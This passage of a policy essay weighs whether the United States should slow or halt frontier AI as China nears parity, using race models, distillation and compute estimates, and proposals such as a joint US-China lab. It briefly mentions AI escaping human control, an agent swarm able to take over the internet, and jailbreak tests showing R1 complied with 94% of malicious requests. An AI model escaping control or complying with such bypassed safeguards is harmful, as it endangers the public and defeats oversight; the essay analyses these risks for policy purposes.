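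Amodei's answer was export controls, because they widen the lead without requiring Americans to hurry, though he admitted they might not work. He had argued a little earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's progress made the controls more important.

Amodei's argument against halting alone also implies that two equal rivals would both refuse to stop, whereas Goldstein and Salib think equality gives them a reason to stop together. Amodei allowed one exception, saying that truly convincing evidence of a danger to civilisation might change both governments' minds. He told people who want a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task".

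His company, Anthropic, developed the argument in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two scenarios for the year in its title. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted Chinese distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead. Anthropic thinks prompt action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, the United States has not acted, Chinese developers are at or near the frontier, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use it to automate repression.

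Anthropic thinks a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

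Those figures show that people could misuse R1 more easily. They are weak evidence about whether a Chinese developer would lose control of a much more capable system, the danger that matters most to advocates of a halt. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends. That is a reason to prefer outside evidence, such as CAISI's tests, for the factual claims, though Anthropic's argument may still be right.

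### How much slowing a lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress, but only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, as Stefan Bauschard explains in *The Race to What?* (2026).

The limit applies to the total delay. Suppose the United States leads by L months and works at a fraction f of its normal speed for T months, while China's speed stays the same. It gives up (1 − f)T months of its lead, so it stays ahead as long as

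(1 − f)T < L.

With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop completely for just under seven months, work at half speed for just under fourteen, or work at three-quarters speed for a little over two years.

Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, in the sequel to that piece, he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. By his own figures, then, the lead would at best cover the shorter delay, leaving the US with no lead afterwards.

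Amodei therefore also wants to widen the lead. According to Kumari, his measures include restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft of model weights. Amodei believes these could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he also worries that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, much of the extra lead would come after it was first needed.

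In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On China, he wants the United States to seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the new hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would also pair domestic safety rules with limits on China's remote access to data centres.

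The slowdown he proposes at home is small compared with a lead of six to twelve months. A law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Even if the whole American industry had done the same, six weeks would have used up only about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

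Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thinks Amodei still gives China too much weight. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges, especially because China might not push the frontier much further once it caught up. He also points out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China does not join. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would still refuse, his real reasons are the lost benefits and his confidence in safety, which have little to do with parity.

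### A model of two racing teams

The idea that a narrow margin makes a race dangerous is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman expressed it mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013.

In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe success.

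Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower prefers to overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose safety only up to

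s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the margin is at least as large as the enmity. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for a wide and a narrow margin.

| Enmity | Wide margin (Δ = 0.6) | Narrow margin (Δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| High (e = 0.8) | 25% | 87.5% |
| Low (e = 0.2) | 0% | 50% |

In the case with a narrow margin and high enmity, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.125. If it chose a more careful 0.3, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2. Winning at that level would be worth almost 0.2 to the follower, compared with 0.06 for letting the leader win, so the follower would overtake.

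This supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei's view that a wide lead lets the leader be careful. But the leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to the hostility between rivals, so reducing hostility works as well as widening the lead. Export controls might increase both. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. If that holds outside their model, accurate comparisons of Chinese and American AI systems could make a close race more dangerous.

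The original model does not include a halt, but we can add one. If the leader withdraws for good, the follower has no rival and can take every precaution. The former leader then gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. With high enmity and a narrow margin, the leader gets 0.2 by withdrawing and only 0.125 by racing. At exact parity, racing leads to certain disaster, so withdrawing is better for any enmity below 1. A wide lead is valuable in this model, but once the lead is gone, a unilateral halt is better than racing.

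That result holds only if the follower is willing and able to build a safe system once it no longer faces competition. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts instead that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. If he is right, a lone Chinese developer would still be dangerous, but if competition makes developers careless, an American withdrawal would remove much of the danger.

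In a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to exploit the pause. Opponents of a unilateral halt have this outcome in mind. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. The model also implies that agreement becomes harder as the winner's expected advantage grows, so officials make the race harder to stop if they keep saying that nothing else would matter.

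### Would a few months' lead give lasting power?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the United States had the kind of lead it fears China gaining. American models stayed months ahead of Chinese ones, but the United States gained no decisive power over China. If China had held a lead of similar length with similar systems, it probably would not have gained decisive power over the United States either.

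By Aschenbrenner's own figures, a short lead also looks less than decisive. He imagines a century of military progress in under a decade, which is a little more than ten times the normal speed. At ten times, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A seven-month lead would be worth about six years, and a two-month lead less than two. Armies with equipment six years out of date can still fight and launch nuclear missiles.

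He replies that a lead of only months could be enough if the intelligence explosion were very fast, because those months might separate human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Anthropic makes a milder argument that more compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better methods, and that an early advantage grows as AI takes over more of this research. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 for this reason. If so, 2023 to 2025 is a poor guide to the next few years.

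But if leads compound mainly through compute, China would struggle to turn a few months' lead in models into a lasting one. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The United States would still have its chips after a halt and could resume training with far more compute than China, unless Chinese systems had by then become good enough to make up for the shortage. A longer halt would give them more time to improve that much.

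A different problem, according to Bauschard, is that people rarely specify what the lead is in. One country could have the best model while the other was ahead in robotics, cyber defence or using AI in factories. Winning a war with AI-driven drones also requires mining minerals, making parts and training units. He wants to see a specific capability that one side can use and the other cannot counter, and he finds Amodei's claim of military domination "more asserted than demonstrated".

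Anthropic's example of such a capability is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure before anyone else had it. A few months' lead would be enough to cause this serious harm, but the harm would be temporary because defenders can use such models too. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

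Anthropic expects militaries to deploy new capabilities in "weeks, not years". In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding disputes the assumption that the technology will spread almost immediately. He is also sceptical of the repeated claim that only two years remain, because he has heard since 2017 that AGI was two years away. His objection to rapid spread is weakest for cyberattacks, which need few new factories or weapons, and stronger for drones and most other military uses.

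The *2028* paper itself makes it harder to defend the premise that a lead in AI models would be decisive. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage. It also warns that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster. If so, the country with the better models doesn't automatically win, and a country that falls behind can recover.

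If this premise is weaker, a unilateral halt of unlimited length is still unacceptable. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, because a gap that kept growing would eventually matter. A short halt becomes easier to defend, however. Losing the lead for a few months would be harmful, especially in cyber, but the loss would probably not be permanent unless those months included a very fast intelligence explosion.

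### Would the winner control what it built?

All of this depends on the assumption that the country with the most capable AI would control it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, disputed that assumption in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He was replying to the "entente" strategy that Amodei had described that autumn, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use it to secure military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark argued that nobody knows how to control systems much more capable than people, so the race is suicidal for whoever builds them first.

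Bauschard finds the same problem within Amodei's essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that AI would remain an obedient tool of the Chinese state. These views are compatible, since someone unsure whether control will work can worry about both cases. Amodei does this in his sentence about alignment risks, where he says that Chinese projects would run those risks and could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided them.

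Someone who holds both views has to say how likely loss of control is. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that the danger exists, and they want a lead to have time to deal with it. They disagree with him about whether a year or two would be enough. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, which implies that his case against halting depends on the belief that it is possible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how he would find out that it was false.

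Opponents of a halt can still answer that if control is impossible, an American halt will not save anyone while China continues, because a superintelligence would be just as harmful if Chinese researchers lost control of it as if American researchers did. A unilateral halt removes the risk from future American systems but not from Chinese ones, so it helps only if it also changes what China does, or if China would have stopped short of superintelligence anyway.

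### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation shows how likely that change in China would have to be. Let p be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and count that outcome as a loss of 1. Let d be the loss if China builds it and keeps control, and count American success as no loss. If China builds it, the expected loss is

p + (1 − p)d.

If the United States continues and has a probability w of getting there first, the expected loss is

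p + (1 − w)(1 − p)d.

A permanent unilateral halt gives the first of these losses if China goes on to build superintelligence, and no loss if it doesn't. Halting is therefore better when the probability that China stops short is greater than

w(1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d).

For illustration, suppose Chinese dominance is 30% as bad as losing control, so d = 0.3. The table shows how high the probability that China stops short must be for an American halt to be the better choice.

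| Probability of losing control | United States 80% likely to win | United States 50% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 36% |
| 30% | 33% | 21% |
| 60% | 13% | 8% |
| 90% | 3% | 2% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern explains much of the disagreement. People who think loss of control is unlikely need good evidence that China would stop before they can support a unilateral halt, while those who think it almost certain need only a small chance of that, because they have little to gain from winning. The required chance also depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be. Someone who considers it as bad as losing control would need a 56% chance of China stopping in the case where the table has 33%.

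The calculation assumes both countries are equally careful. If the probability of losing control were 30% for an American system and 50% for a Chinese one, the required chance in that case would rise from 33% to 43%. If instead China became more careful once it had no rival, and its probability of losing control fell from 30% to 10%, the required chance would drop to 8%. Better evidence about how Chinese developers behave under less pressure would therefore be very useful to both sides.

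Parity lowers every number in the table. A country that halts permanently gives up its chance of winning, and that chance is smaller at parity. But a temporary halt does more harm to a country's position at parity. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and resume with most of its lead, while a country that is level would fall behind at once. Parity is therefore a better argument against a short unilateral pause than against a permanent one. It could still count against a permanent halt if a country that has caught up is also less likely to stop short.

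## Would China overtake if the United States slowed or stopped?

China would probably overtake the United States during a long American halt, but not as soon as a seven-month lag suggests. Chinese developers progress quickly partly because they follow American ones, and they would lose that advantage as they caught up. If current estimates are roughly right, overtaking would take them about a year. Because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, the United States could also slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

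### How a follower saves effort

Fast-following means trailing a leader to make progress with fewer resources. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind and uses far less energy to keep pace.

Distillation is the best-known way for an AI company to do this. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1. That share was 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train on the successful solutions and skip most of the failed attempts. One small model that DeepSeek distilled this way improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test.

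Anthropic has reported rapid growth in distillation of its models. Its first report attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee. In September 2026 Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives 151 million in three months for Alibaba alone. Anthropic made these counts itself and had to judge which customers were distilling.

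Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Much of that work produces small, cheap models for particular tasks. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

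Followers also learn from published methods, and from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

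Training materials get cheaper too. Frontier companies pay a premium for new specialised data and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic marking. A few months later, sellers often offer the same products more widely and at much lower prices. China's own industry for these materials is at an early stage, according to Qian, and Chinese developers still buy them.

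The last major channel is American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, smugglers bring in others, and the largest share comes from renting chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Unlike distillation, access to chips would keep helping China even if American models stopped improving.

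### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed estimate of what distillation is worth. ChinaTalk sets out its steps:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
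3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lag of 6.5.

The result is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. A factor of 16 in compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation therefore equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours likens distillation to having four times as many chips.

Other writers convert compute into time differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts an American lead of only three to six months from five times the compute. A LessWrong forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, instead estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. If it falls 60-fold a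 year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute can match the leader after about eight months. One commenter found a fall of 16- to 26-fold a year more reasonable for benchmark scores. The last column of the table is calculated from each claim.

| Source | Claim | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 16 times the compute gives 13 months | 13 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 times gives 1 to 2 years | 14 to 29 months |
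| AI Futures Project | 5 times goes with a lag of 3 to 6 months | 5 to 10 months |
| LessWrong post | compute needed falls 60-fold a year | 8 months |
| Commenter on that post | compute needed falls 16- to 26-fold a year | 10 to 12 months |

The lower figures probably include some of the benefit of following, because the AI Futures Project is forecasting the actual lag and falling costs on benchmarks partly reflect distillation. Even so, the spread shows the estimate's main weakness. A seven-month lag fits equally well whether compute is worth 13 months and distillation recovers half of them, or compute is worth only seven months and distillation adds nothing.

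Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, about one-sixteenth as many. K2 Thinking was about seven months behind American models when it came out. These figures don't show how much Moonshot gained from the outputs of American models.

To separate the two explanations, the Institute relied on experiments such as DeepSeek's with R1, which ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce evidence. Those experiments gave small models DeepSeek's own reasoning in full. A company distilling a rival's model sees less of the reasoning and wants to improve a large model, so the benefit could be quite different.

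Other estimates are close to the Institute's. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that all the channels together are worth more than 6.5 months, and that the American lead is about nine months counting unreleased models. These two figures cannot both be right if compute is worth only 13 months, because they add up to more than 15.

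### Are Chinese developers simply more efficient?

Perhaps Chinese developers keep up because they get more out of each chip. If so, they depend less on the United States than the Institute's estimate implies, and an American slowdown would slow them less.

Chinese labs have made important discoveries. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, reduces the memory that a model needs while it runs. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating swarms of agents. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that training on a stronger model's outputs does not always improve a model.

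Epoch AI's Anson Ho replies that there is little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, and American companies probably also have the best researchers. Good methods also spread in both directions. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save compute, American companies can use it on 16 times as many chips, so the ratio between the two countries stays the same.

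The reply is persuasive about China's overall position, but Chinese companies could still be better at particular things. Leading Chinese developers also publish much of their work, which lets American companies adopt methods that could have narrowed the gap for a long time if kept secret.

Some Chinese executives themselves worry about dependence on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models, reportedly in part because he feared the White House. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he also said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap with the Americans and would make it hard to surpass them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

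Zhang's ban also shows that a rich Chinese company is preparing to do without American outputs. China may therefore depend less on the United States in 2028 than it does in 2026.

### What is moving the gap now

On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia. The Commerce Department has also tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and parts of Asia now have more capacity than they can rent out, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

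China cannot soon replace those chips with its own. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while the United States makes 6.89 million. Even so, DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

If American chips supply two-thirds of China's compute, losing all of them would cut its compute to a third of the current level. At 3.25 months per doubling, that loss is equivalent to roughly five months. The real loss would be smaller at first, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already own.

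American policy could also narrow the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying them to protect the Chinese chip industry.

American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, but may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. It expects distillers to find ways around these defences. Coding is especially hard to protect because paying customers need to see the code. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that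 technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need other tools.

These defences will test the Institute's estimate. If they hold and distillation is worth 6.5 months, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months as American companies release models that nobody can easily copy. The nine-month forecast reported by Tom's Hardware implies a much smaller effect. Epoch's latest figure cannot show which is right, because it concerns GLM-5.3, which was already out in August, before the defences could have had much effect.

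### Slowing down without stopping

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen in China if the United States slowed down. It builds on proposals for how the United States might do so from the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought. ChinaTalk considers two policies and concludes that the United States could probably keep its lead under either, without an agreement with Beijing.

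Under the first policy, the government limits companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A large cut in compute therefore sets companies back by relatively few months. The following table is calculated from the Institute's figures, starting from a seven-month lead.

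| Share of compute that American companies keep | Lead given up | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.75 months |
| 25% | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 12.5% | 9.75 months | China 2.75 months ahead |

Halving compute therefore shortens the lead by about three months, or 46%. The AI Futures Project's figures give a similar share, about 43%, because both the lead and the months gained per doubling are smaller. Parrack puts US compute at nine times China's instead of 16 times. At 3.25 months per doubling, a ninefold advantage would amount to about ten months.

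The table assumes that China keeps its usual speed. Chinese companies would have less to learn from a slower leader, so the United States should lose less of its lead than the table shows. But the shares are measured against the compute that American companies would otherwise have had, which keeps growing. A fixed ceiling would therefore reduce the lead by more each month, as the companies fell further below that amount.

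Limits on automated research are riskier than they appear in the table. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own development. They would lose that advantage under a limit, while Chinese companies could continue to automate research with their own coding models. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese companies have gained most from following the Americans and are closest to them.

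The second policy is longer safety testing before release, which ChinaTalk does not count as pacing. Chinese developers would wait longer before they could distil new American models, while American companies kept working at full speed, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold and perhaps widen.

Suppose American companies now hold new models for two months before release, and Chinese models trail the released American ones by seven months. The real American lead is then nine months. Now suppose a new rule delays releases by another six months. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released American models, the public lag would stay at seven months and the real lead would grow to 15. If it did not depend on them at all, the real lead would stay at nine months and the public lag would shrink to one. The United States keeps its lead in both cases, but in the second, newspapers would report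 that China had almost caught up. Officials who judge the race by public benchmarks might then abandon the rule even though the real lead had not shrunk.

MTS Live's *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, slowing American models alone would slow AI progress worldwide, with no need for a treaty. The article describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

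### Why a long halt is different

In a halt the leader stops altogether, so the follower's remaining speed decides everything. If the United States leads by L months and stops for H months while China works at a fraction g of its usual speed, the American lead at the end is

L − gH.

If the United States has a seven-month lead and halts for twelve months, China ends five months ahead at full speed (12 − 7 = 5) or one month behind at half speed (7 − 6 = 1). The two countries end level if China moves at about 58% of its normal speed (7 ÷ 12).

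The Institute's estimate implies that without American help, China would be further behind but not permanently slower, because a developer that stays 13 months behind a moving frontier advances as fast as the frontier does. The estimate therefore does not support the conclusion that a dependent China would stay at half speed for as long as the halt lasted.

If the United States halted, Chinese companies could still distil existing American models, which would help them approach the American level but not pass it. To pass it they would need their own research and compute, and on the Institute's figures that work runs 13 months behind the level the Americans would have reached without a halt. After 13 months it would reach the level where the Americans stopped, and it would then continue at full speed. Covering a 6.5-month lag in 13 months is half speed on average, so assuming half speed is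 reasonable only for the first year. The table shows where this arithmetic would put China relative to the United States.

| Length of American halt | China at full speed | China at half speed | China copies first, then relies on its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind | at least 1 month behind |
| 12 months | 5 months ahead | 1 month behind | level at best |
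| 24 months | 17 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 11 months ahead |
| 36 months | 29 months ahead | 11 months ahead | 23 months ahead |

A halt of up to about a year thus looks much less damaging than the usual argument implies, while one of two or three years would probably put China well ahead. Distillation defences would make little difference by then, because they could slow China's approach to the existing frontier but not its own work. Chip controls would matter more, because that work depends on compute.

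The 13-month figure could easily be wrong. It assumes that China's chips and methods keep improving at the usual rate, although American companies produce many of those methods and would presumably publish and leak fewer during a halt. Suppose China had a sixteenth of the compute and got no more chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 16-fold a year, China would reach the halted frontier in a year. If they cut it only threefold a year, which the commenter on LessWrong considered too low, China would still reach it in two and a half years.

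The seven-month lead is also less firm than it seems, because it measures the past. How long China will take to reach the present American level depends on its future compute, talent and methods. scaling01 forecast that China would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that it could take longer than seven.

A long halt would also remove some of the conditions that make pacing safe. Qian argues that neither China's researchers nor its electricity would let it overtake during a period of pacing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and offer less compute for experiments. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn the extra power into useful computing.

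Those obstacles would weaken if the United States did no frontier work for several years. Researchers who came to the United States to build the most capable models would have less reason to stay, and Nvidia would want other customers for chips that American companies no longer needed for training. China would also have more time to build its chip industry. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, but if the United States had stopped, China could overtake it in AI without catching up in chips.

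A lack of money might slow China more than these calculations allow for. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a company at the frontier has to pay for experiments that a follower can skip. The Chinese government could cover the cost if it thought the lead was worth having.

China could also decide to slow down, but Beijing has so far shown no wish to do so in response to American restraint. The state-run China Daily called Amodei's proposal for pacing a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing handles open-weight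 releases. Such a change would limit what Chinese companies publish, but they could keep building more capable models in private.

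## Why might parity make a mutual halt easier to agree?

Parity increases the two countries' joint gain from ending the race, but it also makes cheating on an agreement more tempting. Both may therefore want a halt and still be unable to maintain one.

### Two runners at the starting line

About six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that many Americans had drawn the wrong conclusion from the release. They imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot in the head. They argue that a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at mile zero, should run, but that two runners who start level should cancel the race if they can.

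Goldstein and Salib argue that if China has drawn level, the United States should race less. As a leader's chance of winning falls, so does its expected payoff from racing. The result also becomes less certain. In a race with one winner and one loser, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so it is about five times as large at 50% as at 95%. A risk-averse leader therefore has two reasons to prefer a truce as its rival catches up. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had in fact drawn level, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3.

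As the trailing country catches up, its chance of winning rises, so racing becomes more attractive to it. Parity can lead to a mutual halt only if the leading country becomes willing to stop while the trailing country still is.

A small example shows when both states would agree to stop. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth 0, and calling it off leaves each state with 50. A risk-neutral state cares only about the average outcome. If its chance of winning is p, it expects 100p from racing, so it refuses to stop when p is above 50%. A risk-averse state cares more about avoiding ruin than about gaining dominance. We can represent this by taking the square root of each payoff, which makes winning worth 10, stopping 7.07 and losing 0. This state refuses to stop only if 10p is greater than 7.07, which requires p to be above 71%.

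If one state's chance of winning is p, the other's is 1 − p. Two risk-neutral states would therefore both accept the truce only if each had exactly a 50% chance, while two risk-averse states would both accept it as long as the leader's chance was at most 71%. So Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on risk aversion as well as parity, and they do make it conditional on both countries being averse to losing.

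The footrace leaves out the benefits of better AI that both countries would give up by stopping, and the chance that racing ends in a disaster for both. The table below assumes that the lost benefits reduce the value of a halt to 40 for each country, and that a disaster is as bad as losing. It gives the highest chance of winning (if no disaster happens) at which a country would still agree to stop.

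| Agreement | Chance that racing ends in disaster | Risk-neutral state | Risk-averse state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truce worth 50 to each | 0% | 50% | 71% |
| Halt worth 40 to each | 0% | 40% | 63% |
| Halt worth 40 to each | 20% | 50% | 79% |
| Halt worth 40 to each | 40% | 67% | accepts even if sure to win |

At parity, each state has a 50% chance of winning the race, so both would accept a halt wherever the table shows 50% or more. Two risk-neutral states would prefer a halt only if they thought racing had at least a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. If the shared danger is large enough, parity is unnecessary, because even a state certain to win would prefer to stop. Parity makes the most difference when governments think the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

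A country's chance of winning also depends on more than the current gap between models. American companies have many times as much compute as Chinese ones, so American officials might put their chance at 80% even if the models were level. A risk-averse United States would then accept the halt only if it thought the danger was at least slightly above 20%. Both governments can also be too optimistic. If each believes its own chance is 75%, neither will accept even the truce in the top row, however risk-averse it is by the measure used here.

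### A joint laboratory instead of a halt

Goldstein and Salib do not propose a halt. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they call AI disarmament "a nonstarter". A country that gives up frontier AI also loses the technology's civilian uses, which they expect to matter even more than the military ones, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals.

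Under one proposal, the two governments would back a joint laboratory that merges a leading American company with a leading Chinese one and has enough funding to remain the best in the world. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so sharing the best one would remove the leader's military advantage. A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could develop a better model in secret. But as long as the joint laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would know they had the best model available. They would need transparency about other developers mainly to confirm that nobody had overtaken the laboratory.

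The laboratory would keep building more capable models, so it would not satisfy people who think nobody can yet control such systems. Goldstein and Salib reply that a joint project could develop AI more responsibly, since neither country would have to cut corners for fear of the other.

Under their plan, the two countries would also have roughly equal shares of inference compute, which is used to run finished models. Even with parity in models, an American government with far more chips would have to give up much of that advantage. A halt would let it keep the chips, which might make a halt easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

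It is reasonable to extend their argument to a halt, because a halt also spares each country the risk of domination by the other. But both countries would lose some of the benefits of AI, which is the drop from 50 to 40 in the example. Anyone who extends the argument has to show that the danger of continuing outweighs those benefits.

### Why equal rivals may race harder

Economists who study contests often find that competition is fiercest between equals. In the 1980s Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race with several stages and found that both rivals try harder as the gap between them narrows. A rival who is far behind gives up, and one who is far ahead can relax.

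A simple textbook contest gives the same pattern. Let each side's chance of winning equal its share of the total effort, counting each unit of the leader's effort as a units of the follower's. If the prize is worth 100, each side's best choice is to spend

100a / (1 + a)².

Equal rivals spend 25 each. If the leader's effort is three times as productive as its rival's, each spends about 19, and if it is nine times as productive, each spends 9. Standard theory therefore supports the expectation that parity would intensify the race.

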